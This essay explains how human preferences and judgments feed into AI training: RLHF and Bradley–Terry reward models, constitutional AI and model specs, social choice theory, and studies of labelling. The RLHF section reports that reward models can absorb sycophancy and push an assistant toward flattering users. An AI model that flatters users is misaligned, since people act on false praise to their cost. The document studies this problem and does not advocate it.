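# Preferences and Judgments as Inputs to Decisions about How AI Should Behave

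## Two questions about an AI response, and where the answers go

Companies that build AI assistants ask people which of two responses to the same request is better, and ask members of the public what rules an assistant should follow. They use the answers, which are either preferences or judgments, to decide how the assistants should behave. A preference ranks options by what a person likes or wants, and two people can have different preferences without either being mistaken. A judgment answers a question that a person can get right or wrong, such as whether a response is appropriate or breaks a rule.

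Suppose a woman pastes the first chapter of her novel into an AI assistant, says she will send it to literary agents in the morning, and asks for the assistant's opinion. In response A, the assistant calls the chapter gripping and predicts that agents will compete for it. In response B, the assistant praises the dialogue but says that the first four pages are all backstory, that an agent will probably stop reading on page two, and that the chapter should open with the quarrel in the kitchen. Assume that this criticism is accurate.

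Suppose Daniel is a rater, someone a company pays or invites to compare AI responses. When asked which response he likes, he imagines himself as the writer and picks A, because it is warm and he would enjoy reading it. He picks B when asked which response an assistant should give, because the writer must make a decision in the morning and A would lead her to make a bad one.

Daniel's two choices are consistent. In choosing A he reported his own taste, and in choosing B he applied a standard to an assistant's work. Plenty of people enjoy a lenient teacher and also think teachers should mark strictly. Daniel would contradict himself only if he said both that an assistant should give A rather than B and that it should give B rather than A. Many people would also like the frank response better, so the two questions often get the same answer, though they don't have to.

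### From a comparison to a trained model

Most human answers about AI responses have reached AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as a way to handle goals that are hard to specify, and breaks it into three steps.

The company starts with a language model that can answer questions. A raw model only continues text. In Lambert's example, a raw model completing a sentence about the American president in 2006 names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law and calendar facts. Further training on sample questions and answers mostly fixes this.

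Next the company collects comparisons. The model writes two or more responses to a request, and a rater picks one. If raters rank several responses instead, the company can split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four yields six comparisons. The company then trains a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number for a request and response. A higher number means raters would be more likely to choose the response.

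In the last step, the assistant answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much.

The method rests on the sensible observation, repeated by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can spell it out. But the raters see only a tiny sample of possible exchanges, and the reward model has to extend their choices to new requests, new responses and people who never took part. If most raters chose A for the novelist, the reward model may also score praise highly when someone asks about a business plan. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want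 to hear, among the biases reward models can absorb from large and noisy sets of comparisons. The wording of the question and careless labelling are both possible causes.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimization. This still uses Daniel's choices, so which question he was answering matters just as much.

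### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. For the novelist's two responses it reads:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater who sees both responses chooses A. The responses' scores are r(A) and r(B), which can be any numbers, including negative ones. The function exp(x) raises e, about 2.718, to the power x, which converts each score into a positive strength. P(A over B) is A's share of the combined strength. The right-hand version uses only the difference between the scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability.

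Let r(A) be 1.5 and r(B) be 0.5. The strengths are exp(1.5) = 4.48 and exp(0.5) = 1.65, which add up to 6.13. Since 4.48 divided by 6.13 is 0.73, the formula predicts that raters will choose the flattering response 73 times in 100.

In practice the company sees the raters' choices and has to infer the scores from them. Suppose 100 raters answer "Which do you like?" and 73 choose A. For each comparison, the reward model's training loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If A and B have equal scores, the average loss is 0.69. Scoring A 1 point higher than B lowers it to 0.58. A gap of 3 raises it to 0.86, because the loss for each of the 27 raters who chose B is then about 3. The average loss is lowest when the gap is ln(73/27), or just under 1.

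The assistant can end up favouring a response more strongly than the raters did. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, the last training step multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β × gap), where β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. If the assistant starts out producing A and B equally often and the score gap is 1, A becomes 2.7 times as likely as B when β is 1, and 20 times as likely when β is 3. With β at 3, a response that 73% of raters preferred makes up 95% of the cases in which the assistant gives one of the two.

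This arithmetic has no term for the question raters were asked. Each entry in the data contains a request, the response the rater chose and the response the rater passed over. If only 30 of the same 100 raters choose A when asked the other question, "Which should an assistant give?", the gap becomes ln(30/70), or −0.85, and the same training now pushes the assistant toward frankness. Both reward models fit their data correctly, and a developer who opened the two data files could tell them apart only by the choices.

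Pooling the two sets is worse. A then has 103 choices out of 200, which gives a gap of 0.06, close to a tie. That number measures neither what the raters like nor what they think an assistant should do. A company can produce this mixture even if it asks only "Which response is better?", because each rater must decide which of the two questions that means. The formula doesn't require developers to separate the questions, but they could store the wording with each choice and fit a separate reward model for each question.

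The usual reading of the formula also sits awkwardly with preferences. According to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, RLHF methods assume one true reward function, which people's choices reflect with some noise. On the question of what an assistant should give, that is at least intelligible, because the 30 raters who chose A may have been wrong. On the question of liking, the 27 who chose B made no error. They have a different taste, and the assumption turns it into a measurement fault. (Nor is the pooled score a neutral average: as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it depends on a rule for combining people's choices, which amounts to a hidden voting rule.)

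### Written principles as a second route

A company can also write down how an assistant should behave and train it to follow that description. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model drafts a response, receives one of the principles, and revises the draft to follow it. After several rounds, the final version becomes a training example. A separate model then receives some of the principles, a request, and two responses labelled A and B. The probabilities it assigns to the two labels become training data for a reward model.

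In the novelist's case, a principle might favour the response that gives the user accurate news even when unwelcome, and the model that applies it might assign B a probability of 90%. This method again uses a reward model, but an AI system now does Daniel's job and humans contribute the principle. That moves the problem to whoever writes the principles. Conitzer and colleagues note that the original constitution came about, in its creators' words, "in a fairly ad-hoc way", and suggest that people could vote on the contents instead.

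Longer documents now serve a similar purpose. In May 2024 OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, which *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes as a statement of how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a personal blog post by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, compares the two documents.

The Model Spec has hard rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override, defaults that users and developers can change, and short worked examples. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response supplies the plan, while the response marked as a violation begins by asking the user to justify the venture ethically. Daniel saw a similar pair of responses, but readers of the Model Spec also learn which standard determines the right one.

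According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, a group drawn from many departments approves the final text, and the public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and organised exercises. OpenAI also answers the objection that a clever enough model could work out good behaviour from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". It replies that intelligence does not settle which trade-offs between values to make, and that people cannot debate a boundary nobody has written down.

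The text of a specification does not determine how a model is trained. One recent approach gives the model realistic scenarios and rewards it for showing specific good traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that this improved scores on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including tests in fields that the training scenarios did not cover. The developer was reporting on its own models, but the result suggests that training on a description of good conduct can shape behaviour well beyond the cases the developer wrote out.

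### Which kind of answer each route takes in

The distinction between preferences and judgments doesn't match the one between comparisons and written principles. In the simplest form of RLHF, raters say which response they prefer, but in other versions they pick the response that best meets a criterion such as "helpful" or "unbiased", which is a judgment. The difference is easy to miss because, as Conitzer and colleagues remark, people often call these judgments preferences. Halpern and colleagues use both words for the same labels.

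Written rules can also draw on either preferences or judgments. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Someone who proposes a rule is normally making a judgment that assistants ought to follow it. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), by contrast, about 1,000 people ranked four responses to each request "according to their own preference". A reasoning model ranked the same responses by the Model Spec, and OpenAI turned the largest disagreements between the people's rankings and the model's into proposed changes to the Spec.

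OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in that step. The study recorded individual preferences on particular requests and may not have captured wider social effects, such as mass political persuasion. Nobody went back to ask the participants whether they agreed with the proposed rules. Daniel could have ranked the flattering response first in such a study and still rejected a rule favouring flattery.

Asking for reasons narrows the gap somewhat. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) attached scoring criteria to contested requests, so that a researcher can see why a crowd preferred a response as well as which one it preferred. If two raters choose B for the novelist, one because it identifies the slow opening and the other because it is short, a comparison without reasons records only that both chose B.

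It is not entirely clear whether people's general principles match their choices between actual responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the qualities that people call important with the responses they rate highly. The two hardly matched when the researchers used features of the text as proxies for the qualities, but they matched to a degree when the researchers used other participants' perceptions of the responses. An apparent conflict between what people say and what they reward may therefore come partly from how the qualities were measured, and developers shouldn't take it as proof that the stated principles are empty.

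The company makes several choices that determine how the difference between Daniel's two answers affects the finished assistant. The question it asks determines which of the two answers he gives. The answer format determines what else he can express, since a forced choice between A and B gives him no way to say that both are unacceptable. The choice of rater also matters, because a literary agent probably knows better than Daniel whether page two loses the reader, but not what Daniel likes. When a hundred raters disagree, the company needs a voting rule to turn their answers into one result. If the raters discuss the case first, an argument about the writer's interests might change what they judge appropriate even if they still like the praise.

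## How a judgment differs from a preference

Daniel likes the flattering response A, which is a preference, but thinks an assistant should give the frank response B, which is a judgment. The two differ in whether he can be mistaken, whether he and someone who disagrees with him can both be right, and what else they commit him to.

### Mistake, disagreement and reasons

Daniel can go wrong in saying "I like this response" if he presses the wrong button, says it out of politeness, or enjoys A only because he misread it. But if he has read A properly and enjoys it, no fact about novels or literary agents can show that he doesn't. Such facts can show that "This response is appropriate" is wrong, even when he says it sincerely after careful reading. For example, he may mistakenly think agents are patient with four pages of backstory.

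Some answers that look like preferences are judgments, because they predict what someone else would prefer. If Daniel says the writer would enjoy A, he is predicting her feelings, and he could be wrong, since she may hate being flattered. Raters who stand in for users probably make many judgments of this kind.

Suppose Priya, another rater, finds praise boring and likes B. She and Daniel have told the company two compatible facts about themselves. But if Daniel says A is inappropriate and Priya says it is appropriate, at least one of them is wrong, if they mean the same thing by "appropriate." Priya may be thinking of an assistant that keeps people company, and Daniel of one that edits manuscripts. Once they explain this, the disagreement may disappear, so the test works only when the question specifies the standard.

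People can also disagree because they see a case from different positions. *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy* (Gilardone and Baujard, 2013) reconstructs how the economist Amartya Sen handles such disagreements. From Earth, the sun and the moon look the same size. Sen counts that observation as objective because anyone standing there would make it, but anyone who concludes that the two really are the same size is mistaken, and views from elsewhere can correct the mistake. Likewise, a friend who has never submitted a novel and an agent who reads submissions all week may judge response A differently. It would be odd to call that a difference in taste, since each could learn from what the other sees.

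On some moral questions, Sen allows the truth of "this outcome is better" to depend on the speaker's position. He thinks a murderer and a bystander who failed to prevent the murder should evaluate the death differently. Two people could then say opposite things about one outcome and both be right. This weakens the disagreement test, but the verdicts still aren't matters of taste, because anyone in the same position should reach the same verdict.

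The last test concerns reasons. Preferences are not wholly free of logic: theories of rational choice usually require a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. But that rule governs only the order of the options. Daniel may enjoy flattery about novels and loathe it about business plans, and he owes nobody an explanation. If he judges A inappropriate because the writer is about to act on it, he should say the same about flattering a founder who is about to borrow money, or else point to a relevant difference. And if he learns that she sent the chapter off yesterday and now wants only encouragement, he has lost his reason and must find another or change his verdict. His enjoyment of A can carry on as before. (These links between judgments cause trouble of their own when a group votes on reasons and verdicts separately.)

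### Where the distinction comes from

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences, which are what he actually prefers, from his ethical preferences, which are what he would prefer on impersonal grounds alone. A person finds his ethical preferences by imagining that he has an equal chance of being anyone in society. A landlord might want lower property taxes for himself but prefer higher ones when he imagines that he could turn out to be a tenant. Harsanyi called both of these preferences, but the second is a judgment by the test of mistake, because the landlord can get it wrong, for instance by forgetting the tenants who share rooms.

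Harsanyi also proved a theorem that links individuals to a moral observer. As Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states it, the theorem assumes that the individuals and the observer all satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and that a Pareto condition holds, which means roughly that the observer goes along with whatever everyone prefers. The observer's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, give or take a constant:

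U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, Uᵢ(x) is its utility for person i, and wᵢ is that person's fixed weight. The formula produces a moral ranking from individuals' own utilities. Used this way, the theorem does not provide a method for combining the moral rankings of several observers who disagree. Sen and others objected even to Harsanyi's own use of it as an argument for utilitarianism. A utility in the theorem represents a person's choices under risk, and showing that it measures how well the person's life goes requires a further argument.

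In 1977 Sen distinguished combining people's interests, to find out which policy leaves them better off, from combining their judgments about which policy is better for society. According to Gilardone and Baujard, Sen objected that theorists of voting used a single framework for all such tasks, Kenneth Arrow's theory of combining rankings, and that it was inadequate for interests.

Sen gives his reasons in his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. Voting is natural for elections and committees, he writes, but unsuitable for measuring social welfare. People who don't vote still have interests, and a ballot shows how someone ranks the options, but not how much she stands to gain or lose compared with anyone else. We can be fairly sure that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, but we couldn't work that out from their rankings. Similarly,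 a 73 to 27 vote for the flattering response doesn't show how much flattery would harm the 27. They might find it mildly tiresome, or it might ruin their chances with agents.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguished what people want as consumers from what they think is right as citizens. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about a plan to build a Disney ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Far more of them would visit the resort than would ever hike in the undeveloped valley, yet nearly all of them thought it was wrong to build it. Sagoff concluded that economists make a category mistake when they treat the citizen's objection as another consumer want and ask what the person would pay to satisfy it. Daniel's two answers differ in the same way as the students'.

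Political philosophers applied a similar idea to voting. In 1986, Joshua Cohen set out the epistemic view of voting, on which the standard for a correct decision doesn't depend on the vote's outcome. Voters express beliefs about what that standard requires, and they should adjust those beliefs when other people's votes give them evidence. David Estlund's *Democracy without Preference* (1990) also rejects the idea that votes report preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of an expert panel trying to determine correctly whether a technology is safe. In such cases, majority rule can do more than treat voters equally, because the jury theorems show that, under certain conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter.

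Harsanyi, Sagoff and Cohen distinguish judgments from preferences in different ways. Harsanyi's ethical preferences are impartial, and Sagoff's citizen thinks about what the community should do. A judgment doesn't need either feature. "This medicine will cure me" concerns only the speaker's own interests, but it is still true or false. Cohen's criterion is whether there is a correct answer for the voter to believe in. It comes closest to the three tests, and it is the one that matters when a company decides whether a minority of raters has made an error.

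### Are raters reporting preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers have misdescribed their own data. The argument starts from the formal definition of a preference, which is only an ordering of two options. The ordering may record a disposition to choose one of them, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered, and it doesn't show which.

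People construct preference orderings from reasons. In the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a person evaluates each option under several concepts, such as honesty or kindness, weighs the results against one another as far as she can, and then decides. A developer who records only her decision has little basis for predicting her next one. Sometimes the weighing doesn't produce a ranking. In their example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. If a company forces her to pick, the reward model will learn a difference in score that doesn't reflect anything she thinks.

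In well-known projects, developers asked raters how well a robot achieved its goal, how well a response followed instructions, or whether it was helpful, harmless and truthful. Answers to such questions are goodness-of-a-kind judgments, which are verdicts on how well something meets the standard for its kind. A dog show judge makes the same kind of judgment, and may rank a poodle first without wanting to own one. Yet the researchers who applied RLHF to GPT-3 in 2022 described themselves as aligning it to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

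If the answers are judgments about helpfulness, the developer should treat them as evidence about helpfulness. The reward model then estimates a standard, however roughly, and there is no "true reward function" in anyone's head for it to recover. When the raters' picks conflict with the standard, the developer should correct the picks. The evidence is also narrow, because a score for following instructions doesn't measure what is good for the user overall, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that it will carry over to other contexts.

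They therefore want each AI system to meet the standards that fit its role, which for a general-purpose system are those of a good assistant. A good assistant, on their account, doesn't pretend to know which option is better when the choice is hard. It recognises that a user's deeper values can take priority over her immediate request, and it may refuse to help her harm other people. It must still learn what she prefers. A novelist who asks for bluntness should get it because good assistants take account of such wishes, but her wish alone doesn't determine what the assistant should do.

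Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument that "preference data" is mislabelled rests on the wording of questions in a few influential projects, and they don't count how many datasets it covers. The wording also doesn't establish how raters chose, since someone asked "which is more helpful?" may still pick the response he enjoyed. And OpenAI's collective alignment study did ask people for their own preferences. The argument therefore applies to only some "preference data", and a developer has to check each dataset separately.

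### When everyone should count equally

In discussing how to combine many people's answers, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only how an outcome affects the person herself, from all-things-considered preferences, which also reflect moral and social reasons. Harsanyi again imagined that you might turn out to be anyone, and argued that each person's welfare should therefore count equally. This argument doesn't imply that each person's opinion about a rule is equally good evidence.

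Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example about copyright. Suppose a company asks users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting each user once is enough if the company wants to measure immediate enjoyment. If it wants to know whether the model should produce the stories, the count omits the legal and moral claims of the people who wrote them. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, either out of respect for their claims or because everyone would favour such a policy after understanding its drawbacks and benefits.

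Suppose ten raters label a joke for toxicity. The joke is built on an antisemitic trope, and only two of them recognise it. If the raters were asked "Does this offend you?", the two who recognised the trope said yes and the other eight said no, and nobody made a mistake. If they were asked "Does this use an antisemitic trope?", the eight who said no were wrong, even though they were the majority. A company that trains its model on the majority label teaches it to treat the joke as acceptable.

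To avoid this, developers could choose raters from the groups that the harm affects most. Where disagreement is serious, they could instead give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly, though this rewards exaggeration. Listening more to affected people can be justified by fairness and, separately, because they tend to know more about the harm. The second justification makes sense only if there is something to know about the harm.

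Weighting judgments equally can still be sensible, for example when a company doesn't know which raters are more reliable. But the company is then assuming something about the raters' competence that evidence could overturn. Giving everyone's welfare equal weight is a moral commitment, so tests of raters' accuracy are irrelevant to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a rule for combining answers is only a means, so even someone whose ultimate aim is total welfare might do best with a rule that allows vetoes.

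Somebody must still choose the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate them. If those people can't reach an agreement, developers might follow the norms they would have agreed to, or let different groups run different systems if these do little harm to anyone else. People could still disagree about a lot, including who counts as affected, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect them to agree on norms more easily than on one scale for ranking every outcome.

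### Objections to the distinction

One objection is that a preference is already a judgment, because to say that Daniel prefers A is to say that he judges A preferable. The mathematics seems to support this. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) presents the theory of combining judgments as a generalisation of social choice theory, with judgments of preference as one case.

The paraphrase is fair, but it leaves out what would make the judgment true. Whether a response is "preferable for my own reading" depends on Daniel, while whether it is "preferable as an assistant's reply" depends on what assistants are for. Someone who says that coffee is better than tea sounds as if he is describing the drinks, but will usually retreat to "well, I like it better" when a tea drinker objects. Daniel shouldn't retreat that way about response B. The same theorems can apply to both kinds of statement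 without making them mean the same thing, just as arithmetic applies to both money and sheep. The objection does have some force against all-things-considered preferences. A person can forget something relevant or weigh it badly, so these preferences count as judgments by the three tests, whatever people call them.

A more practical worry is that a judgment about AI behaviour may be a preference about other people's behaviour. Suppose the novelist asks for a violent scene, and two strangers who will never read it say that assistants should refuse. They may have a reason, or they may simply dislike the thought of someone writing such things. Say the scene adds 3 units to her welfare and the thought of it takes 2 from each stranger's. The total is 3 − 4 = −1, so the assistant refuses. If we count only what each person wants for her own life, the total is 3 and the assistant writes the scene.

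Sen met this problem in 1970, when he showed that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and each person's say over private matters such as what to read. Gilardone and Baujard note that he took the result to reveal the importance of mutually tolerant values.

The worry is justified for some answers, and further questions can often identify them. The strangers could be asked whether they would accept the rule if they were writing a war novel themselves. Those who say that violent fiction causes violence could be asked whether they would drop the rule if they learned that it doesn't. Someone who answers "no, I just don't want people doing it" has reported a preference about other people's lives. The company shouldn't count that preference when adding up welfare, and it isn't evidence about what assistants ought to do. People who say "assistants should refuse to help a stalker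 find his victim" are also talking about other people's behaviour, but they can give a reason that concerns the victim rather than their own discomfort.

The most fundamental objection is that moral judgments cannot be correct at all. J. L. Mackie argued that ordinary moral claims purport to describe objective values, and that they are false because no such values exist. A. J. Ayer argued that a person who calls something wrong states no fact and only expresses disapproval. If either is right, "an assistant should give B" might seem to be just another of Daniel's preferences, stated more formally.

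Daniel's beliefs about the chapter, the agents and what the writer will do next are true or false whether or not there are moral facts. Only his further belief, that an assistant shouldn't let people act on false praise, is in dispute. And once a company has adopted a rule against false praise, "A breaks the rule" can be true or false without moral facts, just as "that bishop moved illegally" can be in chess. If the rule is vague, some borderline cases will have no answer, but there will be clear cases too.

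Charles Stevenson, who shared much of Ayer's view, pointed out that people can disagree in attitude, by wanting things that can't both happen. The choice of the rule itself can produce this kind of disagreement. Even if Daniel and Priya each have an assistant that suits them, they can't both get their way about how every assistant should treat every user. This doesn't yet separate moral attitudes from preferences, since flatmates who share a thermostat are in the same position. The demand for consistency separates them better. Peter Geach observed that someone can accept "if flattering her is wrong, then training an assistant to flatter her is wrong" without disapproving of anything, so the word "wrong" can't merely express disapproval there. Simon Blackburn and others have tried to explain how attitudes could still obey logic, and how a person could call her own attitude mistaken, meaning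 roughly that she would give it up if she were better informed or thought more carefully. Philosophers still dispute whether this explanation works. If it does, all three tests still apply in a slightly weaker form.

Suppose it fails, and there are no moral facts or anything that could serve in their place. Then nobody is competent or incompetent to judge the basic standard. It makes no sense to say that 60% of the public is probably right to rank honesty above comfort, and asking another million people brings the company no closer to an answer. The company could defend the vote only as an acceptable way to choose. The negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour would be easier to defend than a search for the correct ones, because their authority comes from agreement, although a thorough sceptic will point out that "fair agreement" is itself a moral phrase. Once people have adopted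 a standard, however, Daniel or a majority of raters can still be wrong about whether response A meets it.

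## How the question put to a labeller changes the label

Suppose the company adopts a rule against false praise and wants to know whether response A breaks it. It can show Daniel the rule and ask whether A breaks it, which is a normative question. Or it can ask him a factual question, whether A says anything good about the chapter that isn't true, and the company can then apply the rule to his answer.

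Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people labelling photographs and online comments reported forbidden features more often than they reported violations of a rule that forbids exactly those features. Logically, the two questions should lead to the same verdict.

Factual labels appeal to developers because they are cheap, look neutral, and can be reused after somebody else has collected them for another purpose. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that using them is standard practice, though few developers disclose how they obtained their labels. The examples the researchers could identify include filters for toxic comments and software that checks what people wear on construction sites.

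### Four invented rules

The researchers wrote four short codes, modelled on real ones. Each lists three features, and an item with any one of them breaks the code.

- The dress code for an office or school forbids clothes that show a lot of skin, carry text or pictures, or include short shorts or a short skirt.
- The school meal policy forbids meals that are high in sugar, contain a lot of fried food, or have less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
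- The apartment building's pet code excludes dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance.
- The forum's guidelines forbid comments that are negative about characteristics such as race or religion, threaten someone, or use obscene language.

For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one feature could arguably be present. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

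In the descriptive condition, a labeller who had not been told about a pet code saw a dog and answered yes or no to three questions: whether it was large, whether it was badly groomed, and whether it looked aggressive. The researchers recorded a violation if the labeller said yes to any of the three. In the normative condition, a labeller read the code, said whether the dog broke it, and then marked which features justified the answer. The researchers applied the rule to each labeller's own answers before pooling them, so the paradoxes of group voting on reasons and verdicts do not arise.

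The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. Averaged across items, the percentage of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 points higher in the descriptive condition for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. If we ignore the direction of each item's difference, the average gap was about 20 points for meals and dogs and 10 for clothing and comments. These figures overstate the effect somewhat. Two groups of 20 people who answer the same question about an evenly disputed item will differ by about 12 points by chance, and these chance differences cancel out across items only if we count their direction.

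The share of items on which the two conditions differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. At the researchers' significance threshold, up to 5% of items can be flagged by chance, so the evidence about comments comes from the average shift rather than from this count. Differences between the conditions were usually more common on disputed items, where at least a fifth of the descriptive labels went against the rest, and 63% of disputed meals differed significantly. In clothing, for example, a skirt is more open to dispute than a man's suit because people have to decide for themselves how short a "short" skirt is.

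### Why the verdicts were milder

The difference from the normative condition remained when a third group answered the factual questions with some context. The researchers added this group because the normative group might have answered differently simply because it knew more. An outfit might show "high skin exposure" for an office and not for a nightclub. They told the third group, for example, that they wanted to know whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, or whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", but didn't mention a rule. The added context made no significant difference to the factual answers for meals and dogs, and for comments it raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

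The if-then rule could also inflate the count, because it gives a labeller three chances to trigger a violation with a careless yes, while someone who judges the whole dog answers only once. If she wrongly says yes 5% of the time on each feature, and her slips are independent, the rule will wrongly produce a violation 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). The researchers found some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. On a sample of the items, labellers who knew the rule gave similar verdicts whether they went through the features before or after giving them. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference either.

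Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge violations give the benefit of the doubt. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large has only misdescribed a dog, but someone who wrongly finds a violation may harm its owner. Let p be a labeller's confidence that the dog is too large, F the cost of wrongly finding a violation, and M the cost of missing one. Finding a violation has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and letting the dog pass has an expected cost of pM, so she should find a violation only if

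p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for saying yes is 0.5, and a labeller who is 60% confident says yes. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 0.67 and she says no, although she is just as sure about the dog's size.

This account is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how serious labellers thought the consequences of a mistake would be. It also doesn't quite fit the pattern across the codes, because the gap was largest for meals and dogs, while a wrong verdict most obviously harms a person when the code covers clothes or comments. The items may differ too much in other ways for that comparison to be conclusive. An experiment that varied the penalty for breaking the same code would be a better test.

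Some of the gap may come from the layout of the form. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language, and the share of tweets they labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed those ratings and found that presenting the two questions together, rather than separately, lowered the share of tweets people called offensive by about 6 percentage points. That is close to the gap for clothing and comments, but far smaller than the gap for meals and dogs.

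Nobody labelled under both conditions for the same code, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual would contradict herself. The researchers also filled the conditions in successive batches instead of assigning each person at random, although the gap persisted when they controlled for age and gender. And there is no independent answer to whether a medium-sized dog is "large". *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, a summary from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, whose director co-wrote the study, concludes that factual labels overstate how common violations are. That follows only if the direct verdicts were right, and a strict landlord could argue that the normative group allowed too many dogs.

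### What the models learned

The researchers then trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, on each set of labels. They tested every classifier on new items, using the verdicts from the normative condition as the correct answers. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often classified items as violations when they weren't.

The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to a larger classifier improved accuracy by 2.1% when both classifiers learned from descriptive labels. Training the smaller classifier on normative labels instead improved accuracy by 5.5%, though results for comments varied a lot between training runs. Developers put a lot of effort into model size but often little into the wording of a labelling task.

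A classifier trained on verdicts has an advantage over one trained on factual labels when both are tested on verdicts, so the size of the gap is more informative than its existence. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this test by arguing that such systems are meant to reproduce the decisions people would make. That is reasonable for a system that removes comments by itself, but a school that wants to flag every possibly greasy lunch for a dietitian to check might be better off with the factual labels.

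### A labeller's own view or a written guideline

People also label the same post differently because they have different ideas of what "hateful" means. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should decide in advance whether to encourage or suppress those differences. In what they call the descriptive paradigm, labellers give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. In the prescriptive paradigm, labellers apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

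In an experiment to illustrate the contrast, 60 people were randomly divided into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

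Average agreement was 73.9% in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. Some of that agreement is luck, which a statistic called Fleiss' kappa removes:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if people assigned labels at random but at the same overall rates. In the first group κ was 0.20, which implies that Pₑ was about 0.67, so people agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. κ was 0.78 in the second group and 0.15 in the third.

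So the impersonal question alone did not produce agreement. People with a short definition seem to have relied on their own views, while people with detailed guidelines mostly applied the guidelines. The second group's high agreement score doesn't show that they labelled the posts correctly, since 20 people who apply a bad guideline will also agree.

Datasets of personal views and datasets labelled under a guideline suit different purposes. With personal views, a developer can study who finds what hateful, but needs dozens or hundreds of labellers for each post to represent a population. Taking a majority vote discards the differences the survey was meant to record, and the developer can't easily tell an unusual belief from a mistake. With a guideline, the developer can trace disagreement to a labeller who misapplied it or to inadequate text. Outsiders can also read the guideline and object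 to it. But no guideline covers every post, and whoever writes it may leave out the people it affects.

Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger and colleagues' paradigms as descriptive, even though the prescriptive one refers labellers to a written standard, as their own normative question does. On their view, a labeller who answers "Is this post hateful?" is judging whether the post has a feature, not whether somebody has broken a rule. That judgment is factual, though subjective, whether she uses her own idea of hatefulness or a platform's definition.

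| Question | Röttger and colleagues | Balagopalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
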